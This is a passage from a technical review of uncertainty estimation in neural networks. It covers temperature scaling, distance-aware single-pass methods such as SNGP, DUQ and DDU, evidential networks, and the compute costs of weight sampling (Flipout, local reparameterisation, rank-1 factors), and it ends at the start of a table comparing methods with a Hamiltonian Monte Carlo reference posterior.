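If three classes have scores of 5, 2 and 1, the ordinary softmax (T = 1) gives them probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. A very high T makes all classes nearly equally likely, and a T near zero gives the top class a probability of almost 1. Dividing the scores by a positive T doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

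As with ensembles, the best T is the one that gives the lowest NLL on held-out examples. Finding it takes one run of the network on those examples and leaves the weights unchanged. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the problem is convex in 1/T and has a single best solution if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that solution, the measured NLL equals the NLL expected under the rescaled probabilities. For example, a two-class network that always reports 95% and is right 90% of the time needs T = 1.34, which lowers its confidence to 90%.

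If the network gets every held-out example right, the best T is zero and every prediction gets 100% confidence. This can happen when the held-out set is small. A network with 95% accuracy has about an 8% chance of classifying 50 examples correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring T to be at least 1, or adding a small penalty to the fit.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 0.055 to 0.019. The ImageNet result is about as low as the 0.022 that IVON reached with 64 forward passes per image, though on a different network. More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling, which replaces T with a full matrix and an offset for each class, has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100 and raised the ECE to 0.255. It can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro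 proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes the predicted class.

As with the ensembles on molecular graphs, fitting T does not always lower ECE. *Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) compares output layers on CIFAR-10 and reports an ECE of 0.051 with temperature scaling and 0.036 without it. But temperature scaling needs so little computation that it is the obvious first baseline, for language models too.

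Temperature scaling is limited because it uses the same T for every input. If an animal classifier gives a photograph of a house number scores of 5, 2 and 1, the photograph gets the same 73.6% confidence as a dog with those scores. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, so it cannot help to separate familiar inputs from strange ones. With more classes the order can change, but the correction still uses only the scores. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, so a distribution shift can undo the correction.

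### Why ordinary confidence ignores distance

Liu and colleagues asked what a network should predict for inputs from outside its training domain, about which the training data give no information. If one wants to limit the worst possible loss, the best prediction is

p(y | x) = a · p_familiar(y | x) + (1 − a) · 1/K

where a is the probability that the input comes from the training domain and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a = 0.5, a prediction of 90% should fall to 50%. They proved this for a broad family of proper scores that includes NLL and the Brier score. The rule is deliberately cautious. A network that has seen only lorries can reasonably give "lorry" a good probability for a pickup truck, and Liu and colleagues accept that a uniform guess is too pessimistic in such cases.

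To follow the rule, a network needs some estimate of how far an input lies from the training data. An ordinary output layer instead measures the distance from the boundary between classes. Suppose the score difference between two classes is a feature h, and the training examples of the first class have h near 2. The network assigns those examples about 88% confidence. It assigns 99.995% to an input with h = 10, although that input is far from the training data.

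Changing the output layer is not enough, because the features may no longer distinguish unfamiliar inputs from the training data. For example, a network can learn to sort photographs of red and green apples by colour alone. Nothing in training stops it from discarding shape, so a red car can end up with the same features as a red apple. This is called feature collapse, and it leaves any output layer unable to tell the two inputs apart.

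The usual remedy is to limit how much the hidden layers can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here h(x) stands for the features of input x, and d is a meaningful distance between inputs. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit prevents trivial changes, such as slight pixel noise, from moving the features far.

### SNGP

Liu and colleagues' SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes both parts of the network. In the hidden layers, it uses the structure of residual networks, where each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes distances by a factor of at most α, with α below 1, the block changes them by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, so the correction is too small to cancel the difference between two inputs.

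Spectral normalisation enforces this during training. After each step, it estimates the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. If that factor exceeds a chosen limit c, it scales the matrix down so that the factor equals c. The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance about 1,000-fold or stretch it 58-fold. A much lower limit would leave the blocks little room to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore tune c on validation data and aim only to preserve distances approximately.

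The new output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model that bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two inputs is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is 0.61 for features one unit apart and 0.01 for features three units apart. An exact Gaussian process would have to invert a matrix with one row for every training example, so SNGP uses random features instead. A prediction works as follows:

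1. Run the input through the network to get its features h.
2. Compute φ = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Wh + b), where W and b are random numbers that never change, D is the number of random features and σ² sets the scale.
3. Compute the class score m = φᵀβ, where β holds the trained output weights.
4. Compute the variance of the score, v = φᵀΣφ.
5. Divide m by √(1 + πv/8) and apply the softmax.

SNGP builds up Σ, the covariance of a Laplace approximation for β, during the last pass through the training data. Each training example reduces the variance for inputs similar to it. For inputs far from all the training examples, the score returns towards zero and the variance rises to its maximum, so the prediction approaches a uniform guess. Step 5 acts as a temperature that depends on the input, with T = 1.6 at a variance of 4 and T = 3.0 at a variance of 20. With 1,024 random features, Σ has about a million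 entries, which is small compared with most networks. The random features are periodic, however, and Liu and colleagues saw some periodic artefacts in the uncertainty on a one-dimensional example.

Liu and colleagues' first paper on SNGP, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), found it competitive with a deep ensemble in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs, with the speed and accuracy of a single network. The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of chatbot requests. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise rank SNGP among the strongest single-network methods. But SNGP has only one set of features, so it cannot show the disagreement between networks that learned different ones. Liu and colleagues recommend combining several SNGP models whenever possible.

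### DUQ and DDU

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), which van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the softmax with a separate score for each class. The score is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the input's distance from the class's centre in feature space and σ sets the scale. At a distance of 0.5σ the score is 0.88, and at 3σ it is 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be close to zero, which marks the input as unlike every class.

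To prevent feature collapse, DUQ penalises the network during training when its output responds too weakly or too strongly to small changes in the input. Liu and colleagues found that this penalty could make deep residual networks unstable to train and that it restricted the network too much on CIFAR-100. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. DUQ reached 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on Stanford Dogs, which has photographs of 120 breeds, it reached only 12.9% even after the penalty was tuned, compared with 56.4% for ordinary training. DUQ therefore seems suited to problems with few classes.

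DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), published by Mukhoti and colleagues in 2023, keeps the softmax. After training a network with spectral normalisation, one fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. A new input has high epistemic uncertainty if its features have low density under all the Gaussians. The softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty. For a network trained on digits, a blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 would have high density and high entropy, while a photograph of a shoe should have low density whatever the softmax gives.

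DDU's density score does not change the predicted probabilities, so DDU by itself leaves ECE unchanged. DDU also becomes unwieldy with many classes, because it stores a covariance matrix for each one. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so a full covariance matrix has 4.2 million entries, and the thousand matrices needed for ImageNet would take up about 17 gigabytes. Liu and colleagues say that SNGP has a computational advantage over such methods when there are many classes. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a warning from Postels and colleagues that the epistemic estimates of all these single-network methods depend heavily on the architecture and the training choices.

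### Variational Bayesian last layers

Another way to avoid repeated passes is to apply Bayesian inference only to the final layer, where formulas can give the averages over the weights. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, that layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11.2 million weights. The last-layer Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian over the final layer's weights after training. Variational Bayesian last layers, which Harrison and colleagues introduced in 2024, learn the Gaussian during training, together with the rest of the network.

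The mathematics is simplest when the network predicts a quantity. Let the prediction be w · h plus noise of variance s², where h is the vector of features and the final weights w have mean m and covariance S. Averaging over all possible w gives a Gaussian with

mean = m · h and variance = hᵀSh + s².

The first part of the variance is epistemic and the second aleatoric. If h = (1, 2), the two weights are independent with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and s² is 0.10, the epistemic part is 0.08 and the total is 0.18. For h = (3, 6), the epistemic part rises to 0.72.

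Training doesn't require sampling weights either, because the expected squared error has an exact formula, (y − m · h)² + hᵀSh. This avoids the noisy gradients that limited Bayes by Backprop. The average of a softmax has no exact formula, so classification needs an approximation, such as the division in step 5 of SNGP.

The method treats the features as certain, which Gillis and Trappenberg consider the main weakness of restricting uncertainty to the last layer. If a red car and a red apple have the same features, they also have the same variance term, hᵀSh.

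Even so, the method did well when Hofman and colleagues used it to choose training examples. They started with 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and added the 1,000 with the highest uncertainty in each of nine rounds. Variational last layers and DUQ both came close to the deep ensemble. But choosing by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone, so the result is only weak evidence that either method measures the epistemic part well. On two tabular datasets, the best of the uncertainty methods were simple calibration methods, the family that includes temperature scaling, which do not estimate epistemic uncertainty.

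### Evidential networks and their critics

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities instead of a single set of them. In the version Sensoy and colleagues published in 2018, this is a Dirichlet distribution with one positive parameter αₖ for each of the K classes, equal to 1 plus the "evidence" for that class. If α₀ is the sum of the parameters, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, and the epistemic uncertainty is K/α₀.

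With three classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 30 for each class, the probabilities are the same but the uncertainty is 0.03. An ordinary softmax outputs only the probabilities, so it cannot distinguish the first case, an input unlike anything in training, from the second, a familiar input that is ambiguous.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that this number does not behave as epistemic uncertainty should. The training data contain labels but not the correct amount of evidence, so the amount has to come from minimising the loss. The average NLL over a Dirichlet distribution is ψ(α₀) − ψ(αₖ), where k is the true class and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. For an input that belongs equally often to two classes, the loss is 1.00 when both parameters are 1, 0.72 when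 they are 10 and 0.70 when they are 100. It keeps falling towards 0.69 as the evidence grows, whether the training set has ten such inputs or ten thousand.

Evidential training therefore includes a penalty on unwarranted evidence. In a very flexible network, the level of evidence then depends on how strong a penalty the user chooses and hardly on the amount of data, but a Bayesian posterior narrows as data accumulate.

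Experiments support the criticism. Ni and colleagues trained an evidential network on growing subsets of CIFAR-100, and at some sizes its epistemic uncertainty rose when they added data. In the ImageNet tests of Hofman and colleagues, two evidential methods were worse than a single ordinary network at ranking likely mistakes and among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images. Neither group is neutral, since Ni and colleagues propose a rival method and Hüllermeier co-wrote both the 2022 criticism and the ImageNet study.

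Researchers have responded mainly by improving the method. DAEDL accounts for the density of the features, much as DDU does, and F-EDL replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution. The original method scored 79.1 out of 100 (the area under the precision–recall curve) at separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 91.2 for F-EDL and 86.9 for an ensemble of ten networks. The F-EDL figure comes from its developers, and the ensemble classified CIFAR-10 more accurately, at 93.8% against F-EDL's 91.2%. These results support the practical defence that a score which reliably flags strange inputs is useful whether or not it should be called "epistemic". They do not resolve the theoretical objection, and the ImageNet results suggest that the success may not carry over to larger problems.

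Ni and colleagues try to address the objection directly with DAPPr, a method that scores each possible prediction by the best fit to the training data that any network making that prediction could achieve. Finding the best network for every prediction is infeasible, so they assume that a large network can fit any single example without affecting the others. The target for each training example then reduces to the loss on that example, which again does not depend on how many similar examples there are. In their CIFAR-100 test, however, DAPPr's uncertainty still fell steadily as the amount of data increased.

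### When one pass is slow

A method that needs only one forward pass can still be slow, because the work before and after the pass can take most of the time. Ni and colleagues timed several methods on Stanford Dogs, using the same graphics card and mini-batches of 128 images.

| Stanford Dogs | GPU memory (GB) | One training epoch (s) | Inference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.3 | 36 | 52 |
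| DUQ | 27.3 | 248 | 52 |
| Posterior network | 12.4 | 106 | 96 |
| Original evidential network | 12.3 | 37 | 52 |
| F-EDL | 12.4 | 37 | 61 |
| DAEDL | 12.3 | 37 | 264 |
| DAPPr | 12.3 | 37 | 52 |

(A posterior network is an evidential network that derives its evidence from a learned density model of the features.)

An epoch of DUQ took 6.9 times as long as an ordinary one, so five independent networks would have trained in less time. This is probably because its penalty requires the gradient of a gradient at every step. DUQ also needed more than twice the memory and ran out with mini-batches of 256.

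DAEDL trained as fast as an ordinary network but took five times as long at inference, about as long as running five networks one after another. The likely reason is that it evaluates a density for every image after the forward pass. These ratios are rough because the inference times probably include other work, such as loading images; even the ordinary network took longer for inference than for a training epoch. The original evidential network and DAPPr added at most a second per training epoch and no time at inference.

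## What it costs to draw many weight configurations per mini-batch

Single-pass methods predict without drawing weights, but variational training needs draws at every step to estimate the gradient of the expected loss. Bayes by Backprop and IVON normally draw one set of weights per step and use it for every example in the mini-batch. This makes the step almost as fast as an ordinary training step, but the gradients are noisier.

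### Sharing a draw, or giving each example its own

Averaging the gradient over several draws of the weights reduces its noise. Each draw needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten draws per step take about ten times as long as one. Memory use need not grow, because the computer can process the draws one at a time and keep a running sum of the gradients.

One could instead give every example in the mini-batch its own draw. The number of multiplications stays roughly the same, since each example passes through the network only once, but each example now needs its own weight matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, which take up 33.6 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. For this one layer, separate draws for 256 examples take up 8.6 gigabytes and require 4.3 billion random numbers. A large language model can have hundreds of such matrices.

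Drawing separate weights for each example is also slower, because a graphics processor has to fetch new weights from memory for every example instead of fetching each weight once and using it for all 256. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) points out that separate draws replace one large matrix product with many small vector–matrix products, which the standard fast libraries of the time usually could not run in parallel. *Bayesian Neural Networks* likewise describes separate draws as extremely computationally demanding, and adds that one draw for the whole mini-batch represents the variability of the weights poorly.

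### Why a larger mini-batch does not remove the noise

In ordinary training, a larger mini-batch reduces gradient noise. The examples are independent, so the variance of their average gradient is inversely proportional to their number. Using the same weight draw for every example in the mini-batch breaks this independence. If the draw happens to push an important weight too high, it shifts the gradients of many examples in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the shift. Kingma and colleagues showed that this shared part of the variance does not shrink as the mini-batch grows.

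Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, split the shared part in two. They assume that the displacements of different weights from their means are independent and symmetric around zero, as they are for independent Gaussians. One can then draw the displacements for a layer in two stages without changing their distribution. The first stage draws a base matrix of displacements. The second flips the signs of randomly chosen rows and columns. For one entry of the gradient, they define three quantities:

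- α is the variance of the gradient from a single example, including both the choice of example and the weight draw.
- β is the average covariance between the gradients of two examples that comes from sharing the sign flips.
- γ is the average covariance that comes from sharing the base matrix.

For a mini-batch of n examples, the variance of the average gradient is then

separate draws: α/n

one shared draw: α/n + ((n − 1)/n)(β + γ)

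shared base matrix, separate sign flips: α/n + ((n − 1)/n)γ

The third case is Flipout. If α is 1, β is 0.002 and γ is close to zero, then with 8,192 examples the variance is 0.00012 with separate draws and 0.0021 with a shared draw, about 17 times as much. Going from 512 to 8,192 examples reduces the variance 16-fold with separate draws. With a shared draw it reduces the variance by less than half, so most of the extra computation is wasted.

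In every network that Wen and colleagues measured, α was far larger than β, and β far larger than γ. Only the nonlinear part of the displacements' effect on a gradient contributes to γ, because the linear part averages to zero over random sign flips. When the displacements are modest, their effect is roughly linear, so γ should be small.

### Sampling activations instead of weights

Kingma and colleagues found a way to get the effect of separate draws without making any weight matrices. The weights of a layer affect the loss only through the layer's outputs, and there are far fewer outputs than weights. Let aᵢ be the inputs to a layer for one example, and let the weight from input i to output j be Gaussian with mean μᵢⱼ and standard deviation σᵢⱼ. The output before the nonlinearity is the sum bⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so bⱼ has

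mean γⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢμᵢⱼ and variance δⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢ²σᵢⱼ².

(This γⱼ has nothing to do with the covariance γ above.) One can therefore compute the mean and variance and draw the output directly as

bⱼ = γⱼ + √δⱼ · ζⱼ,

where ζⱼ is standard normal noise, drawn separately for each example. Suppose a unit has inputs of 1 and 2, weight means of 0.5 and −0.1, and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2. Its output has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. If ζ is 0.5, the output is 0.51.

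The local reparameterisation trick uses two matrix products instead of one. The first computes the means of the layer's outputs, and the second, with squared inputs, computes their variances. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a mini-batch of 256, the trick needs about a million random numbers instead of 4.3 billion.

The trick also reduces the noise in the gradient from a single example. When one draws weights, 4,096 random numbers feed into an output, and the effect of any one weight's noise on the loss is nearly lost among the others. This makes it hard to tell from the loss whether that weight's σᵢⱼ should grow or shrink. With the trick, only one random number affects the output. The resulting gradient is the average of the weight-draw gradients over all the draws that would have produced the same output, so its variance cannot be higher than theirs.

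However, the trick is exact only if the network uses each weight once per example. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a single weight draw affects the outputs at all positions and makes them correlated. Drawing the output at each position separately would ignore these correlations, as if the layer used different weights in different parts of the image. Recurrent networks have the same problem because they reuse their weights at every time step, and so do transformers because they multiply every token by the same matrices.

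Dropout also puts noise on activations, and it automatically draws separate noise for each example. Wen and colleagues believe this is the main reason noise on activations is far more common than noise on weights. A variant called Gaussian dropout multiplies each input to a layer by noise with mean 1 and variance p/(1 − p), where p is the dropout rate. Kingma and colleagues showed that this exactly matches a distribution over weights in which each weight's standard deviation is proportional to its size. At a dropout rate of 50%, the standard deviation equals the size of the weight. This let them learn the dropout rates by minimising a variational objective instead of fixing them in advance.

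### Flipout, step by step

Flipout works on convolutional and recurrent networks too. It draws one base matrix of displacements D for the whole mini-batch. For each example it then draws two vectors of random signs, s with one entry per input and r with one entry per output. The displacement of the weight from input i to output j becomes sᵢDᵢⱼrⱼ. Writing W for the mean weights, output j before the nonlinearity is

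Σᵢ xᵢ(Wᵢⱼ + sᵢDᵢⱼrⱼ) = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢⱼ + rⱼ Σᵢ (xᵢsᵢ)Dᵢⱼ.

The right-hand side contains no matrix specific to the example, so the computer can process the whole mini-batch with two large matrix products. It multiplies the inputs by W and the sign-flipped inputs by D, flips the signs of the second result according to r, and adds the two. Suppose an example has inputs of 1 and 2, and the displacements are 0.1 and −0.2. With all signs positive, the noise adds 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 to the output. For another example with the same inputs but the sign of the second flipped, the noise adds 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

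Each example's displacements have the same distribution as in an ordinary draw, so the gradient remains unbiased. The draws are not fully independent, because the size of each weight's displacement is the same for every example. But the variance of an average depends only on variances and covariances, so averaging uncorrelated gradients reduces the variance as much as averaging independent ones. For the layer above, Flipout needs 33.6 megabytes for D and about two million random signs for 256 examples. Wen and colleagues found that they could reuse the same signs for every mini-batch without any loss in performance.

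Flipout's two assumptions exclude distributions with correlated weights, such as SWAG's, because flipping signs would destroy the correlations. Flipout therefore suits the independent Gaussians of Bayes by Backprop but not the more flexible alternatives.

### When Flipout pays for itself

Wen and colleagues tested the theory on a fully connected network for handwritten digits, a deep convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a recurrent language model. They froze each network partway through training and measured the variance of its gradients at mini-batch sizes from one to about 8,000. With a shared draw, the variance stopped falling somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples, whereas with Flipout it kept falling in inverse proportion to the mini-batch size over the whole range. Local reparameterisation gave even lower variance on the fully connected network, as expected.

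These measurements used very wide noise, with a standard deviation equal to the size of each weight. A narrower distribution produces less covariance between examples, so the variance would level off only at larger mini-batches.

Wen and colleagues also trained two small digit classifiers using Bayes by Backprop with mini-batches of 8,192. Flipout needed about a third as many iterations as sharing one weight draw across the mini-batch. Each iteration took about twice as long because Flipout requires a second matrix product, so training was about 1.5 times faster overall. The final test error was about the same for both methods. To improve accuracy, they reduced the weight of the KL term by a factor of ten, which makes the fitted distribution narrower than it would be under the standard objective.

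Flipout's gain depends on the size of the mini-batch. With the illustrative values of α and β above and 32 examples, Flipout would lower the variance by only 6%, while using the same extra computation to double the mini-batch would lower it by nearly half. The two options are equally effective at about α/(2β) examples, which is 250 here, and Flipout is the better use of computation for larger mini-batches. At 8,192 examples, doubling the mini-batch would reduce the variance of a shared draw by only 3%.

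The language-model results fit this only in part. On a character-level model with mini-batches of 32, Flipout barely improved the test score, from 1.230 to 1.227 bits per character. On a word-level model with mini-batches of 40, it reduced perplexity from 75.7 to 73.2. The word-level experiment randomly switched off weights to prevent overfitting, and giving each example its own pattern of disabled weights may help in ways that gradient variance does not measure.

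### Different draws on different devices

Large training runs already divide each mini-batch among several processors. If each processor uses its own weight draw, the covariance terms shrink without any extra passes. With k processors, the variance is

α/n + ((n/k − 1)/n)(β + γ).

In the case with 8,192 examples, having eight processors each draw their own weights would reduce the variance from 0.0021 to 0.00037. Flipout would reduce it further, to 0.00012, but would take twice the computation. Wen and colleagues confirmed that Flipout kept an advantage when four processors each drew their own weights.

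Shen and colleagues use this approach for IVON. In their ImageNet runs, each of eight processors used one draw per step. Their code can also take several draws per processor, with a full forward and backward pass for each. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, more draws per training step improved both accuracy and NLL, but each additional draw helped less than the one before. They say a single draw often gives reasonable results. Anyone who has enough compute for more draws could instead train for longer or use larger mini-batches, and Shen and colleagues observed that both seem to help IVON more than they help SGD.

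Even with one draw per step, IVON lengthened training by a fifth and raised peak memory from 21.8 to 23.2 gigabytes for the GPT-2 model with 125 million weights, and from 23.7 to 27.7 gigabytes for the one with 355 million. Shen and colleagues list the computation for weight draws among the method's limitations and think it will be difficult to avoid. They suggest looking for versions of the variational objective that need no random draws.

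### Overheads measured in 2026

The most detailed recent measurements come from Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train two language models with 7 billion weights each, OLMo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 mathematics problems, a program checked the final results, and training made the better answers more likely. Drawing weights from IVON's fitted Gaussian made the answers more varied. The table gives the computation per step on eight H200 processors.

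| Weight draws per step | Answers per problem | Arithmetic, relative to no draws | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AdamW) | 16 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| 4, answers compared within each draw | 4 per draw | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| 4, answers compared across draws | 4 per draw | 1.01 | 4.18 |
| 4, answers compared within each draw | 16 per draw | 4.00 | 9.63 |

One draw added 1% to the time. Dividing the 16 answers among four draws added almost no arithmetic but made each step about 50% longer. The software that generates the answers can hold only one set of weights at a time, so it has to load each draw and process a small batch before loading the next. Venkatkrishna and colleagues expect better software to remove most of this overhead, which seems plausible, but current tools still have it. With 16 answers from each of the four draws, the arithmetic quadrupled and the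 time rose 3.5-fold.

Additional draws improved scores modestly. On six mathematics benchmarks, OLMo 3 averaged 43.0 without weight draws, 42.7 with one and 43.2 with four when training compared answers within each draw. Qwen2.5-Math scored 45.4, 46.2 and 46.4. The standard errors were about 0.5 and 0.4, so going from one draw to four made no clear difference with this method of comparison. Comparing answers across all four draws gave 44.0 and 46.9. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute this larger gain to the greater variety of answers in each comparison, a benefit specific to this kind of training. Two draws produced most of this gain. In the version with 64 answers per problem, more draws helped substantially, but part of that improvement may come from the larger number of answers.

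The noise in these experiments was also very narrow. IVON's width formula normally uses the number of training examples, here about 17,000, which would have given each weight an initial standard deviation of about 0.24. Venkatkrishna and colleagues used a billion instead for OLMo 3, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.001. At 0.003, training collapsed when they compared answers across draws. Sharing a draw adds little variance to the gradient when the noise is this narrow, because β shrinks roughly with the square of the width. The timings are useful, but the scores are weak evidence of how many draws a wider distribution would need.

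Another approach corrects the gradient for noise without changing the number of draws, as Daheim and colleagues did for IVON in 2026. Their method occasionally computes a gradient on a very large batch and stores it with the distribution at that step. At each later step, it computes the mini-batch gradient under both the current and the stored distribution. It then uses the difference between the stored large-batch gradient and the mini-batch gradient under the stored distribution to correct for how unrepresentative the mini-batch is.

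On GPT-2 with 125 million weights, the correction lowered perplexity from 18.0 to 17.4 after the same number of steps. But it roughly tripled the number of gradient evaluations, and using mini-batches three times as large instead gave similar results. The correction was no faster than plain IVON per gradient evaluation. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it also gave a clear gain per step that disappeared when measured per example processed. One reason may be that the two gradients at each step use separate weight draws, so their difference can cancel noise from the choice of examples but not from the draws.

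### Noise on rows and columns only

Another option is to sample fewer numbers in each draw. Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, start from the BatchEnsemble formula, in which each member's weights are W ∘ (r sᵀ). They fit a single value for each entry of the shared matrix W and a distribution over the vectors r and s, so each draw randomly rescales whole rows and columns of W.

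For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a draw consists of 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. Separate draws for 256 examples take up 4.2 megabytes instead of 8.6 gigabytes. As in BatchEnsemble, the whole mini-batch needs one product with W, whereas Flipout requires a second product. A mean and a standard deviation for each entry of r and s add 0.1% to the layer's parameters, whereas giving every weight its own standard deviation doubles them.

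Dusenberry and colleagues justify using such a small distribution by citing earlier findings that a few directions matter most. In one of the studies they cite, matrices of rank one to three captured most of the variance of a fitted distribution over the weights.

Because a distribution over r and s needs so little memory, one can fit several and combine them in a mixture, which covers more than one solution. Ten components add 0.4% to the parameters of a ResNet-50, whereas an ensemble of ten adds 900%. Computation still grows with the number of components, because every example has to pass through the network once for each. Dusenberry and colleagues kept the total number of passes per step constant to stay within memory. Accuracy, NLL and ECE on CIFAR-10 all improved from one component to eight but got worse at sixteen. They suspect this happened because each step then covered only a sixteenth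 as many different examples as with one component. They used four components for their main experiments.

On ImageNet, the method had better accuracy, NLL and calibration than the original ResNet-50 and BatchEnsemble, on both ordinary and corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it also beat Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network with a distribution over every weight. Replacing BatchEnsemble's fixed vectors with distributions mainly improved NLL, ECE and performance on unfamiliar data, while using several components mainly improved accuracy. Randomly scaling both rows and columns, rather than only one of them, made little difference on ordinary test images but improved results on corrupted ones.

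The method can represent only a restricted form of uncertainty. If r doubles for one output, all the weights leading into that output double together. The scaling factors for the inputs apply to every output in the layer, so it would be hard to represent the earlier example of two weights whose sum is well determined but whose difference is not. The method also doesn't include any uncertainty about W itself.

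### Randomness in only part of the network

The last option is to give most weights a single fixed value and keep a distribution over the rest. How much computation this saves depends on where the random weights are. If they are all in the last layer, the rest of the network can run once per example, and every draw can reuse the resulting features. For a ten-class ResNet-18, a hundred draws of the last layer need less than 1% of the arithmetic of one full pass. If the random weights are in the first layer, every draw changes the inputs to all later layers, so the whole network has to run again.

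*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (Daxberger et al., 2020) introduced another option for the Laplace approximation. It selects a small set of weights from anywhere in the network, fixes the rest at their trained values, and fits a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the selected weights. For 10,000 weights, that matrix has 100 million entries and takes 400 megabytes at four bytes per entry, compared with about 500 terabytes for all of ResNet-18. The method selects the weights with the largest estimated variances, since fixing those would lose the most uncertainty. It keeps correlations among the selected weights, which independent Gaussians ignore. Like any Laplace approximation, it needs no weight draws during training.

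*Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) lets all the weights change, but only along a few directions. The method records the weights visited during ordinary training, finds the directions in which they varied most, and samples along those, so a draw needs only a handful of random numbers. This often gave better results than methods that treat all the weights independently. Its uncertainty also grew with distance from the training data, which was difficult to achieve with earlier Bayesian methods.

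*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compares fully and partly random networks across four inference methods and eight datasets, and finds no systematic benefit from making every weight random. Partly random networks matched the fully random ones and sometimes beat them, while using less memory and typically training faster. The paper disputes what most people had assumed, that making only some weights random saves computation but is a less principled method.

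The paper also proves that partly random networks are universal approximators of conditional distributions, meaning that a suitable network with some random weights can approximate any distribution of outputs given the inputs as closely as desired. The fixed weights can transform a small amount of randomness into whatever form the predictions require, so fixing some weights need not limit what the network can express. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the right weights, or that the network will be uncertain about inputs far from its training data. The experiments are a stronger argument for saving the computation, but they can only compare one approximation with another. A fully random network with a poor approximation might perform worse than a partly random one with a good approximation, even if the exact posterior over all the weights would have outperformed both.

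## Whether a closer approximation to the posterior gives better calibration

If the Bayesian account is right, calibration should improve as an approximation gets closer to the posterior. Testing this requires a reference very close to the posterior, which takes an enormous amount of computation for a network of useful size. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced one in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* and measured how far practical methods were from it.

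### The Hamiltonian reference

Their reference uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, computing gradients over all the training data and keeping the accept-or-reject correction. Samplers for large networks usually drop both. The main network was a ResNet-20. They replaced its batch normalisation, which makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its mini-batch, and trained without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), because neither technique fits a well-defined likelihood.

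Each simulated path lasted πα/2, where α is the prior's standard deviation. Frictionless motion in a Gaussian with standard deviation α has a period of 2πα, and after a quarter of that period it reaches a point independent of where it started. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each path takes 70,248 steps, and every step requires a pass through 40,960 images. One draw took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. The study ran three chains of 290 draws each, using the first 50 draws of each chain only as warm-up, which required 61 million passes through the data in total. The deep ensemble of 50 networks in the same study required 25,000 passes. Izmailov and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use.

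The convergence check compared the variation between chains with the variation within them. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the standard diagnostic was below 1.1, where 1 means that a single chain varies as much as all the chains combined. Some individual weights had much higher values. The chains therefore agreed about predictions without having covered the same parts of weight space. That agreement is enough to use them as a reference for predictions, but it does not prove that they converged.

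The table shows how closely each method matched the reference on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Agreement is the share of images for which the method and the reference choose the same class. Distance is the total variation between their class probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, averaged over the images. For example, if there are two classes and one is given a probability of 0.9 by the method and 0.8 by the reference, the distance is 0.1.

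| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, no augmentation | Accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | Distance |
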